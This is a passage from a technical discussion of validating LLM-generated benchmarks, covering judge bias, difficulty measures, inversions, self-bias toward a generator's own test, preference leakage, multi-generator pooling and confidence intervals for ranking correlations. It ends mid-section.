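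The judge also gave difficult questions lower ratings. Yuan and colleagues showed this with MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers they assumed to be correct. Qwen-Plus wrote longer analyses of harder problems, and longer analyses tended to come with lower ratings. Once the researchers controlled for length, difficulty no longer had a significant effect on the ratings. A laboratory that deletes every question a judge rates poorly will therefore lose some good, hard questions.

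Gema and colleagues tested four models on finding the faults in MMLU. Given passages from a search engine, Claude 3 Opus found 84% of the faulty questions, but roughly five out of six questions it flagged were sound. The models date from 2024, and newer ones are probably better. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision among 100 from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But about 28 of the roughly 30 invalid questions had grading problems, such as a program that accepted "$7" but not "$7.00". Only about one had a wrong answer in the key, so the result is almost no evidence of how well o1 finds wrong answers.

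Model judges can even prefer generated questions to those written by experts. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *CHIMERA*, took mathematics and physics problems from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, which people wrote. Two other models ranked sets of three problems, one from each source, for clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning. They didn't know where the problems came from. First place earned three points and last place one:

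| Source of the problems | Average from o4-mini | Average from Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.67 | 2.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.20 | 2.18 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 1.14 | 1.30 |

An average of 1.14 means that o4-mini put the human-written problem last at least 86% of the time. But the comparison wasn't entirely fair, because o4-mini had already approved all of GPT-5's problems when it helped filter the collection they came from. The human-written problems had not gone through that filter.

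The rankings also didn't match difficulty. The small model Qwen3-4B solved 37.5% of the problems in the GPT-5 collection but only 7.3% of those in Humanity's Last Exam. Zhu and colleagues created their problems as training data, and training on them improved Qwen3-4B on most tests, but that improvement doesn't show how many of the answers are right.

A judge is most useful for deciding which questions people should check first. People should also check some of the questions it approved, because half of the faults in Yuan and colleagues' sample were in approved questions.

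### Questions that are too easy

A benchmark with a fully correct answer key is still useless for comparing models if they all answer nearly every question correctly. This happened with GPT-4.1-mini's test, on which almost every model scored close to 100%.

Deleting questions that every model answers correctly widens the gaps between scores but adds no information. It only saves computing time. Suppose two models score 85% and 80% on 1,000 questions, and every model answers the same 700 correctly. On the other 300, the two models score 50% and 33%. The gap has grown from 5 points to 17, but it is still a difference of 50 questions.

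It is better to generate harder questions, but simply asking for them doesn't work well. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini for questions at ten levels of difficulty. For questions like those in MMLU-Pro, the requested level had a Spearman correlation of only 0.021 with the error rate of the tested models. When GPT-4o mini rated the difficulty of its finished questions, the correlation was still only 0.089. It rose to 0.415 when GPT-4o mini took the test itself. The researchers had it answer each question T times without the key and calculated

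difficulty = (number of answers that differ from the key) / T.

Having the model answer the questions measured their difficulty better than predicting it did, but this measure doesn't separate hard questions from those with an incorrect answer key. If the key for an easy question is wrong and the model always gives the right answer, the question gets the highest possible difficulty, 1.

### BenchMaker's criteria and remedies

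BenchMaker combines this measure with several other remedies. Yuan and colleagues judge the results by ten criteria in four groups:

| Group | Criteria | How they measure them |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | Correct, clear items; match with the requested subject | Ratings from a model judge, corrected for the length of its analysis |
| Diversity | Variety of words, of meanings and of knowledge | Word frequencies, embeddings, and patterns of right and wrong answers |
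| Difficulty | Accurate difficulty labels; a hard enough top fifth | Error rates of the tested models |
| Whole benchmark | Agreement with a human-written test; similar results after rewording the request; low cost | Correlations, and the time and money per item |

They started with a plain prompt and added the remedies one at a time. To increase variety, the program gives each question randomly chosen attributes and keeps the one of five candidates whose wording differs most from earlier examples. To reduce errors, the generator checks its work after each step and starts again if it finds a mistake. It then answers the finished question several times. If its most common answer differs from the key, it compares the reasoning behind the two answers and chooses one. To increase difficulty, the program shows the generator its hardest questions so far and strategies for writing harder ones.

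These are the results for mathematics, on a scale where the correctness of the human-written test is 1:

| Version | Correctness | Error rate on the hardest fifth | Knowledge diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.67 | 64% | 0.37 |
| With more variety | 0.62 | 63% | 0.37 |
| With checks at each step | 0.92 | 56% | 0.37 |
| With a second look at disputed answers | 1.02 | 52% | 0.36 |
| Full system, with harder questions | 0.93 | 77% | 0.40 |

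As the answer key improved, the hardest questions became easier for the tested models. Yuan and colleagues suggest that wrong answers in the key had made these questions look harder than they were. The last step raised the error rate to 77% but lowered correctness from 1.02 to 0.93, so some of the added difficulty may come from new mistakes in the key.

The remedies meant to increase variety changed the questions' wording but not what they tested. Knowledge diversity, which measures how often a model gets one of two questions right and the other wrong, stayed at 0.37 while the variety of words rose considerably. However, a question with a wrong answer key also counts as diverse, because it produces unusual results.

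The first version of the paper described BenchMaker as equal to or better than human-written tests on all metrics. In the version published in July 2026, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe it as comparable on most metrics. The later description fits the table better, since even the full system's questions are less correct than those in the human-written mathematics test. Questions cost half a cent each, so a laboratory can afford to generate far more than it needs and spend its money on checking them.

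### Repeats

*YourBench* counts questions as repeats if the similarity of their embeddings is above 0.9 (1 means identical). It keeps one question from each group of repeats and can give it a weight equal to the size of the group.

These weights make the score less precise. Suppose 100 questions remain, of which 90 have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 10. The effective number of questions is

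(Σw)² / Σw² = 190² / 1,090 ≈ 33.

One lucky guess on a question with a weight of 10 raises the score by more than five points. A laboratory should give every remaining question the same weight unless it has a good reason to think repeated questions are more important.

Questions with similar wording can also test different facts. For example, questions about the half-lives of iodine-131 and caesium-137 may have nearly identical embeddings. Two questions that test the same fact about a repair protein could both remain if they are worded differently. A person should look through some of the groups before the program deletes anything.

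Removing invalid questions can also make a benchmark more routine and less varied. If a laboratory pooled o3-mini's valid but routine questions with Qwen2.5-32B's more varied ones, a strict validity filter would keep a larger share of o3-mini's. Counting the questions on each topic before and after each filter would show part of this change.

### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

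Once several models have taken the test, their answers can reveal faults that every earlier check missed. *Benchmark²* (Qian, Huang and colleagues, 2026) looks for *inversions*, questions that a larger model gets wrong and a smaller model from the same family gets right. It compares models only within families because size is a more reliable guide to ability there.

In this invented example, a family has three models, which gives three pairs to compare for each item:

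| Item | Small | Medium | Large | Inversions | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Right | Right | 0 | A useful question |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | 0 | Too easy |
| 3 | Right | Right | Wrong | 2 | Wrong key, or an exception that only the large model knows |
| 4 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1 | A lucky guess |
| 5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | Too hard, or a wrong key that no model matches |

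There are three inversions in 15 comparisons, a rate of 20%. Qian and colleagues convert the rate into a score,

alignment = exp(−12 × inversion rate),

and consider a score above 0.6 good. The science test ARC scored 0.87, which corresponds to inversions in about 1% of comparisons. SIQA, a test about social situations, scored 0.23, or about 12%. SIQA did badly in all four model families, so the questions are a more likely cause than the training of any one family.

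A single inversion is weak evidence against an item. If two models both guess on a four-option question, there is a 0.25 × 0.75 ≈ 19% chance that the smaller one is right and the larger one wrong. Qian and colleagues compared ten pairs of models on each item, and their preferred threshold, which allows one inversion but not two, kept 84% of the items.

The researchers also selected about 35% of the items by combining this score with a measure of how well an item separates models. The smaller test's ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.93 with the full ranking (Kendall, like Spearman, measures agreement in order). Random selections of items averaged 0.91, so most of the agreement did not depend on the selection method. The selected items did give more stable rankings when the researchers resampled them. On these items, Qwen3-32B's average rose from 69.1% to 92.3%, and the smallest DeepSeek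 model's fell from 28.5% to 15.2%. Some of this widening of the gap is automatic, since the selection removes questions on which large models do worse than small ones.

Using these statistics to choose questions for people to check is therefore safer. Truong and colleagues searched nine human-written tests for questions that low scorers on the rest of the test got right more often than high scorers. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each test and found real faults in up to 84% of them. In one MMLU question, the answer marked correct was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it rises.

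The method works best with many varied models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. No single statistic found all the faults. The statistics rely on the test measuring one general ability. A radiation biology benchmark with a few dosimetry questions may break this assumption, because models that are good at calculation may know less biology. The statistics could then flag sound dosimetry questions.

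Item 5 in the table shows another limit. A question that every model fails because its answer key is wrong produces no inversions. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with coding tests at Meta. Its system accepts a test only if stronger models beat weaker ones by at least five points and all scores are between 10% and 85%. These rules rejected a deliberately trivial test on which the models scored 91–95%. But when engineers reviewed 30 tasks from the accepted tests, they rated six as poor, and four of those were unclear or left out necessary details.

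Requiring a known order could also produce a test that only confirms what its makers already believed. Shahidi and colleagues built their tests using Claude models, so they checked for this with GPT models. GPT-5.5 scored 65.8% on the finished tests, while the older GPT-5.4 scored 60.5%. This is good evidence that the selection did not just reflect quirks of the Claude models, at least for coding.

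### Keeping only what the strongest model gets right

A quick way to clean a benchmark is to delete every question that the strongest available model gets wrong. This removes many questions whose answer key is wrong, but it also removes valid questions that the model fails and keeps those where the model agrees with a wrong key.

Suppose 75 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a filter keeps only the questions where the strongest model's answer matches the key. The model correctly answers 90% of the 925 questions with correct keys. It also matches 25 of the wrong keys because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the questions. The filter therefore keeps about 833 questions with correct keys and 25 with wrong ones, which lowers the error rate from 7.5% to 2.9%. But to remove 50 questions with wrong keys, it also deletes about 92 with correct keys, including many of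 the hardest. The strongest model now scores 100%, while a better model that answers every question correctly scores only 97%.

A person could check the 142 disputed items instead. At 24 minutes each, the pace of Islam and colleagues' experts, this would take about 57 hours, compared with 400 for the whole benchmark. It would keep the hard questions but miss the 25 shared errors, because those items are not disputed. To estimate the number of shared errors, an expert has to check a random sample of the items on which the model and the key agree.

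## Checking whether the benchmark favours its generator or related models

When the answer key is wrong, a tested model usually loses a mark, but a model that makes the same mistake as the generator gains one. The generator is the model most likely to repeat its own mistakes. *Self-bias* is the advantage a model has on a test it wrote. It distorts any comparison that includes the generator. It can also matter to a laboratory that tests only small models, if some are related to the generator and others are not.

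### Measuring self-bias

A generator's raw score on its own test can't reveal self-bias, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a set of reference models that take the same test:

relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-written test.

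Suppose a generator scores 84% on its own test and the reference models average 70%, giving it a relative score of 1.20. On a human-written test, it scores 66% and the reference models average 60%, giving it a relative score of 1.10. Its self-bias is the difference, 0.10. Without self-bias, it would have scored 1.10 × 70% = 77% on its own test, so 7 of the 18 points between its two scores come from self-bias and the other 11 from easier questions.

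Dividing by the average doesn't remove every effect of difficulty. If the reference models average 95%, no relative score can exceed about 1.05. The generator in the example would then seem disadvantaged on its own test even with a perfect score. The measure is only useful on tests that leave the best models room to improve.

Yuan and his co-authors used BenchMaker, which some of them had developed, to generate tests with seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. Every model took every test. The human-written tests were MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 70%, these figures correspond to about seven and four percentage points.

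The results for single models are less reliable than the averages. A model that has memorised part of MATH gets too high a relative score on it, which makes its self-bias look too low. A statistical check suggested such memorisation for two of the seven models on MATH and four on MMLU-Pro. Memorisation doesn't affect the averages, because the same seven models also served as the references. Their relative scores on any test average exactly 1, so memorisation that raises one model's relative score lowers the others' by the same total.

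### Where the advantage comes from

Yuan and colleagues divide self-bias into three parts. To measure each one, they replaced a single ingredient of a human-written test with the model's own work, or the reverse:

| Source of the advantage | Test used to measure it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | Human questions, key written by the model | 0.092 (67%) | 0.055 (80%) |
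| Choice of questions | Model's questions, reworded and answered by o3-mini | 0.025 (18%) | 0.008 (11%) |
| Language style | Human questions reworded by the model, human key | 0.021 (15%) | 0.006 (9%) |

OpenAI's o3-mini did the annotation in the second row because doing that much by hand would have been impractical. The percentages are shares of the three parts' sum, which is larger than the self-bias they are supposed to explain (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics). The parts must therefore overlap, so 67% and 80% are rough figures. Still, wrong answers in the answer key contribute far more to the self-bias than the other two parts.

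This happens because a model tends to agree with itself more than with other models, whether or not it is right. Suppose that, on one question, model 1 answers A 80% of the time and B 20%, while model 2 answers A 40% of the time and B 60%. If each model answers twice, model 1 agrees with itself 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time and model 2 52% of the time, an average of 60%. They agree with each other only 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 44% of the time. Yuan and colleagues prove that this pattern holds on average for any group of models, though a single model may be an exception.

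The proof assumes that a model writes the answer key the same way it later answers the questions. BenchMaker nearly meets this assumption because it generates questions from a description of the task, not from documents. But if GPT-4.1 misreads a table in a radiation biology paper while writing a question, it has no special tendency to repeat the mistake when it later answers from memory. Only mistakes from its own knowledge are likely to recur. Self-bias should therefore be smaller on questions written from documents than these experiments suggest.

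The number of wrong answers in the key also limits the generator's advantage. If 7.5% of the key is wrong, as in the textbook items that Majurski and Matuszek checked, and the generator repeats 70% of these mistakes while other models match 30%, the generator gains 0.075 × 40 = 3 percentage points over them.

### When the generator also grades the answers

Self-bias can be much stronger if the same model writes the test and grades it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that have relatively little training data: Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them graded the translations. These are the average ranks, where 1 is best:

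| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 1.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 1.12 |

Xu and colleagues found that each of three models ranked itself first. They measure self-bias as the rank a model gives itself minus the average rank the other two give it, so a negative number means the model favours itself. For Claude, this is 1.12 − (1.56 + 1.78) / 2 = −0.55. The method needs no human-written test, but it assumes the other two models' rankings are correct.

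To separate writing from grading, the researchers also had an independent translation metric grade the translations, and then had the models grade translations of texts written by people:

| What the model does | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts only | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| Grades the translations only | −0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| Does both | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

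Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because all three models favoured themselves more when they both wrote the texts and graded than when they only wrote the texts. But Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves even more when they only graded. The texts were different, so the second row isn't strictly comparable with the others, but it suggests that grading is the larger problem.

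A factual test with a fixed key avoids most of this bias, because a program compares the letters and no model acts as judge. The bias from writing the texts seems to depend on the language. The models' Bemba and Aymara were often repetitive. 22% of Gemini's texts contained long runs of repeated phrases, and Gemini was better than the other models at cleaning up its own repetition in translation. When the models wrote in English, the bias from writing was between −0.08 and 0.05. This bias is a smaller concern for a laboratory that generates its questions in English than for one that needs them in a language the generator writes badly.

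When the models had to supply a translation along with each text, they wrote texts that were easier for them to translate. On Bemba, Gemini's error score fell from 8.5 to 2.7. A generator that writes factual questions from memory can likewise make the test easier for itself by leaving out facts it would get wrong.

### Generators that gained no visible advantage

Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the astronomy questions in AstroMLab 1 but scored 77.6% on them, behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (85.0%), Llama-3-70B (80.6%) and GPT-4o (80.4%). Ting and colleagues conclude that the questions don't visibly favour Gemini models.

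This rules out a very large self-bias but not one of the size that Yuan and colleagues found. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o averaged 82.7% on the questions. A self-bias of 0.058 would add 0.058 × 82.7 ≈ 4.8 points to Gemini's score, so Gemini might have scored only about 73% on equally hard questions written by someone else. It would have ranked behind the other three models with or without the bias. Only a second astronomy test, written by people or by another generator, could have settled the matter. Still, Gemini was given the full review articles when it wrote the answer key, which is a good reason to expect a small effect.

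Checks on other kinds of task have mostly found little favouritism. *DevBench* (2026) describes 684 candidate coding tasks from each of three generators. Models did not do significantly better on tasks from their own developer's generator, after adjustment for each model's general ability and other differences. In *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026), GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama models each generated a test about spotting anomalies in text, and none of the four families came first on its own test. The second result is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen almost a third of the time if each family had an equal chance of winning each test.

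An average can also hide large effects. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test for agents that use software tools, models scored on average only half a point higher on tasks generated by their own model family. But GLM-5.1 scored 71.9% on its family's tasks and 46.4% on the rest. Its family's tasks raised its overall score to 50.3%, and without them it was level with the third-placed model. GPT-5.4-mini scored 28 points higher on its family's tasks than on the rest, and MiniMax-M3 scored 19 points lower. Some of these differences must be due to one set of tasks being harder than another. Even so, a user choosing between GLM-5.1 and its nearest rival would need the separate scores.

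### When only smaller models take the test

The model that wrote the radiation biology laboratory's benchmark is not one of the candidates, so any bias towards itself doesn't matter. The small models' ranking could change only if the benchmark favours some of them over others.

Xu and colleagues had their three large models write and grade tests for three open models, again using translation from Bemba:

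| Open model | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.16 |
| Mistral Large | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.63 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.34 | 2.56 | 2.29 |

All three benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. The researchers conclude that such a benchmark remains reliable when the generator is much better than the tested models. This makes sense, because a much stronger generator makes fewer mistakes on questions that are hard for small models, so they have fewer wrong answers to match. But the open models also differed a great deal, with average ranks about half a place or more apart, so a moderate bias could not have changed the order. It could change the order of two small models of nearly equal ability.

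The table also includes one pair of related models, Gemini and Gemma, both made by Google. Gemma ranked no higher with Gemini as the generator than with GPT-4.1. However, Gemma was so close to first place on every benchmark that favouritism could have raised its rank only slightly.

Related models could still gain an advantage on other tests. Developers often *distil* a large model, meaning they train a smaller one on its output. The small model can then learn the large one's mistakes as well as its knowledge. Suppose GPT-4.1 wrongly states that a certain protein starts the repair of a DNA break, and a small model learns this from GPT-4.1's output. If the same mistake is in the answer key, the small model's wrong answer is marked correct and an unrelated model's right answer is marked wrong.

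Specialised models are especially likely to have been trained on another model's output. *AstroMLab 2* (Pan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the AstroLLaMA chat models, whose training data included 10,356 conversations that GPT-4 had generated from abstracts of astronomy papers. Gemini wrote the test used to evaluate them, so any mistakes they learned from GPT-4 had no direct link to the answer key. If GPT-4 had written the test, the key could have contained the same mistakes and favoured these models.

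### Evidence about relatives

The closest evidence for tests with a fixed key comes from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They rescored 71 models' answers to human-written MMLU questions, using one strong model's answers in place of the correct key. Weaker models' scores rose, often most for models from the strong model's developer. Models more accurate than the strong model scored lower than they had with the correct key.

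Errors in the answer key can raise a weak model's score and lower a strong model's. Suppose the key is wrong on 10% of the questions. A weak model answers 20% of those correctly and gives the same wrong answer as the key on 50%, so it loses two percentage points and gains five, a net gain of three. A strong model answers 60% of them correctly and matches the key on 25%, so it loses six points and gains 2.5, a net loss of 3.5. The errors bring the two models' scores 6.5 points closer together.

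The same study can be used to estimate roughly how much a related model might gain. On a second leaderboard, with 349 open models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, against 13% expected by chance. This rate was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same developer and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. A small model that shares both with the generator might therefore match its mistakes about 14 points more often than an unrelated one does. If 7.5% of the answer key is wrong, and both small models get all of those questions wrong, the related model gains 0.075 × 14 ≈ 1 point. Distilled models might gain more, but Kim and colleagues did not measure the effect of training on another model's output. A one-point advantage could change the order of two models with close scores, but not of two models five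 points apart.

Research on *preference leakage*, a judge's tendency to favour models trained on its own output, has studied only judges. For *Preference Leakage* (2025), Li, Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then trained copies of two small base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models judged which of two of these trained copies, or students, gave the better reply to open-ended requests. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does, its average is 50%. Its 60% win rate is a fifth higher than that average, so its leakage is 20%. The published score averages this figure over the two students being compared.

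With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, average leakage was 23.6% when the teachers themselves were the judges. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were other models from the same series as the teachers, and to 2.8% when they came from an older series. For the students of GPT-4o and Llama, leakage was close to zero. The smallest students benefited most, so leakage may especially distort comparisons between small models.

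Mathematics and other questions with a definite answer showed the least leakage. The judges seem to have responded largely to style. A simple classifier could identify which of the three teachers had trained a student from the student's replies 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the replies to remove their style, the leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A laboratory that uses open-ended questions should therefore choose a judge unrelated to any tested model.

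### Checking without a human-written test

A laboratory with no human-written test in its field can check for favouritism by using a second generator. Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad (2024) propose a *bias factor* for this in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark*. For each test, they subtract the average score of all models from a given model's score. The bias factor compares this difference on the model's own test with the average difference on tests by other generators.

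The same calculation works for a relative of the generator. Suppose a laboratory has GPT and Claude models write questions from the same papers, and one of its candidates was trained on GPT's output:

| | GPT's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate trained on GPT's output | 62% | 57% |
| Average of all candidates | 55% | 53% |
| Difference | +7 | +4 |

Relative to the others, the candidate scores three points higher on the test its teacher wrote. But with 1,000 questions in each test, this difference has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so it could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take about 5,000 questions per test. Such a check can detect strong favouritism but will usually miss an advantage of one or two points.

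The results from Maheshwari and colleagues only weakly support their conclusion that smaller models favour their own tests and larger ones don't. The smaller Mixtral model had a higher bias factor than the larger one (0.061 against 0.016), but more than half of its total came from a single set of tweets. GPT-4o had a higher bias factor than GPT-4o mini, and both Llama models did slightly worse on their own tests than on others.

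### Reducing the bias

The simplest precaution is to choose a generator unrelated to any of the tested models. This requires knowing who developed each tested model, which base model it started from and whose output it was trained on. Developers don't always disclose the last of these. If the tested models come from many families, there may be no generator unrelated to all of them, in which case it is better to use several generators.

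Yuan and colleagues combine several generators in four steps:

1. **Share the topics.** Each generator lists attributes that questions could have, such as a topic or a number of reasoning steps. Every generator then sees all the lists, merges the best attributes and writes its questions from the merged list.
2. **Reword the questions.** For each question, the program picks one of the generators at random to rewrite it without changing its meaning, so that no test has a single style.
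3. **Check the key.** All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it compares their answers and reasoning, then decides whether to change the key.
4. **Pool the tests by weight.** The program combines the tests and takes more questions from generators whose results agree with the overall results.

The weights in the last step start out equal. The program calculates each model's average score over all the tests, then the Pearson correlation between these averages and the scores on each test. The correlations, divided by their sum, become the new weights. For example, if three tests have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their weights are 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The program recalculates the averages with the new weights and repeats the process until the weights stop changing.

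The following results are for questions generated with BenchMaker. Correlations are Pearson correlations with the human-written tests. The starting self-bias differs from the earlier figures because this experiment used more reference models.

| Version | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language | Correlation, language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
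| After steps 1–3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
| Pooled with equal weights | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Pooled with calculated weights | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

The correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, averaged over these two tasks and a third on common sense, and over BenchMaker and a simpler generation method. Most of the gain came from pooling, partly through dilution, since each generator in a pool of five wrote only a fifth of the questions. With equal weights, self-bias was 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven.

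The calculated weights add little in a small pool. With three generators, they raised the correlation only from 0.909 to 0.912, because three tests give little information about which one is unusual. The weighting also assumes that the majority is right. If two generators share a bias and the third doesn't, the program could give the best test the lowest weight.

Checking the answer key has a similar weakness. According to o3-mini, it raised the accuracy of the mathematics key only from 87.7% to 89.2%, leaving more than a tenth of the answers wrong. One reason may be that models make many of the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten model judges, and a higher one among the most accurate judges, even those from different companies. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of questions would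 both be wrong on 1% if their errors were independent, but on 2.9% if their errors had a correlation of 0.21.

Taking the answers from existing data avoids many of these mistakes. In *SOMA* (2026), a test about first-person videos, the generator is also one of the tested models, but it only fills in question templates. Fixed rules derive the correct and incorrect options from the video annotations. A laboratory could do the same for facts it already has in a reliable table, such as the half-lives of isotopes.

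Yuan and colleagues' full procedure uses about 30% more tokens. The laboratory probably doesn't need all of it, because part of the improvement came from removing the advantage of generators that also took the test. It could have two or three unrelated generators write equal numbers of questions from the same papers and rank its small models on the whole pool. It could then repeat the ranking, leaving out each generator's questions in turn. If the winner changes when a related generator's questions are left out, the laboratory should treat the top models as tied until people have checked the questions on which they differ.

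## Comparing the results with human-written tests

The most direct way to check a generated test is to run the same models on it and on a human-written test from the same field, even a small one, and compare the results. If the field has no human-written test, a laboratory can try its generator and prompt on a neighbouring field that has one, and assume the method works about as well in its own.

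### Making the comparison

1. Choose at least ten models from several developers, including some that are close in ability, since those are the hard choices.
2. Run them on both tests with the same prompt, settings and grader, and without access to documents.
3. Compare the order of the models.
4. Compare the scores, including their average and how far apart they are.
5. Calculate an interval for each correlation.
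6. Repeat the calculation without the weakest and strongest models.

Spearman correlation is the usual measure for the third step. *EvalBuilder* (2026) also uses *pairwise accuracy*, the share of model pairs that both tests rank in the same order. This is easier to interpret than Spearman correlation, because a pairwise accuracy of 90% means that the two tests rank one in ten pairs differently. Kendall correlation contains the same information. Without ties, it is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so 90% corresponds to 0.8.

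*EvalBuilder* also checks models whose scores on the human-written test were not used to build the generated one. If a developer keeps adjusting a prompt until the benchmark ranks ten familiar models in the right order, it may rank an eleventh less accurately.

### The Fisher interval

A correlation from a handful of models is a rough estimate, and its uncertainty is lopsided. If the estimate is 0.9, the true value can't be more than 0.1 higher, but it can be much lower. The statistician Ronald Fisher dealt with this by converting the correlation r to a scale without limits:

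z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

On this scale the error is roughly normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of models. The 95% interval for z is therefore z ± 1.96/√(n − 3). To get the interval for the correlation, convert both ends back with

r = (e²ᶻ − 1) / (e²ᶻ + 1).

These are the intervals for a measured Pearson correlation of 0.90:

| Number of models | 95% interval |
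|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.53 to 0.98 |
| 13 | 0.69 to 0.97 |
| 21 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

More questions make each model's score more precise but don't increase n, the number of models. For a Spearman correlation ρ, a common correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + ρ²/2), which widens the confidence interval somewhat.

The formula assumes that the models are a random sample, that they are independent and that their scores roughly follow a bell curve. None of these assumptions is quite true of language models. Two versions of Llama, for example, share much of their training, so they count as fewer than two independent models, and the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

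*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) allows for this by resampling whole model families. A program draws families at random, with repeats allowed, recalculates the correlation each time, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The study had 31 families, and this method would be unreliable too with only six or seven.

### Eight models on two radiation biology tests

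Gokdemir and colleagues at Argonne ran eight models on their generated questions and on 335 questions from a study guide for a professional exam in radiation and cancer biology. These are the percentages of correct answers, first from memory and then with passages that a search program found in the research papers:

| Model | Generated test | Exam | Generated test, with passages | Exam, with passages |
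|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 83.0 | 66.5 | 86.4 | 67.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.9 | 64.4 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 77.6 | 56.0 | 85.3 | 58.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.5 | 48.4 | 83.7 | 55.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 73.7 | 49.4 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 47.1 | 37.7 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
| OLMo-7B | 38.0 | 44.6 | 44.3 | 26.9 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 17.6 | 8.9 | 43.4 | 26.3 |
| Average | 61.7 | 47.0 | 74.7 | 53.7 |

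The paper doesn't give a correlation between the two tests, but the scores are enough to calculate one. From memory, the models come out in nearly the same order on both. Only Gemma and Mistral swap places, and SmolLM3 and OLMo. Each of these four models moves by one rank, so the squared rank differences add up to 4, and

Spearman = 1 − 6 × 4 / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.95.

Pairwise accuracy is 26 out of 28, or 93%. The Pearson correlation is 0.91, which gives a Fisher z of about 1.55. With eight models, the 95% margin is 1.96/√5 ≈ 0.88, so the 95% interval is about 0.67 to 2.43 for z and 0.59 to 0.98 for the correlation. The data are consistent with both near-perfect agreement and a much weaker relationship.

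The swap between Gemma and Mistral means little, since about three exam questions separate them. The reversal between SmolLM3 and OLMo is more puzzling, because SmolLM3 leads by nine points on the generated test and trails by seven on the exam. Gokdemir and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the exam questions that need no mathematics, and OLMo leads by one question on those 189. Nearly all of its lead on the exam comes from the other 146 questions, of which OLMo answered about 41% correctly and SmolLM3 about 26%.

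When SmolLM3 received passages from papers, its score on those 146 questions rose to about 65%. Research papers are unlikely to improve a model's arithmetic that much, so SmolLM3 may have often failed to give a usable answer without them, as TinyLlama probably did on the exam. Such failures can also inflate the correlation between two tests that use the same prompt and grader, because a model that handles the prompt badly does poorly on both, regardless of its knowledge of radiation biology.

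### Why a wide range of models raises the correlation

TinyLlama scores so far below the other models that it strongly affects the Pearson correlation. Without it, the correlation falls from 0.91 to 0.81, and the interval for the remaining seven models runs from 0.15 to 0.97.

This usually happens when people compare models that differ greatly in size. Take two tests that measure exactly the same ability, so that only random error separates their results. If the models' true scores have a standard deviation of σ and the random error on each test has one of ε, the expected correlation is roughly

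r = σ² / (σ² + ε²).

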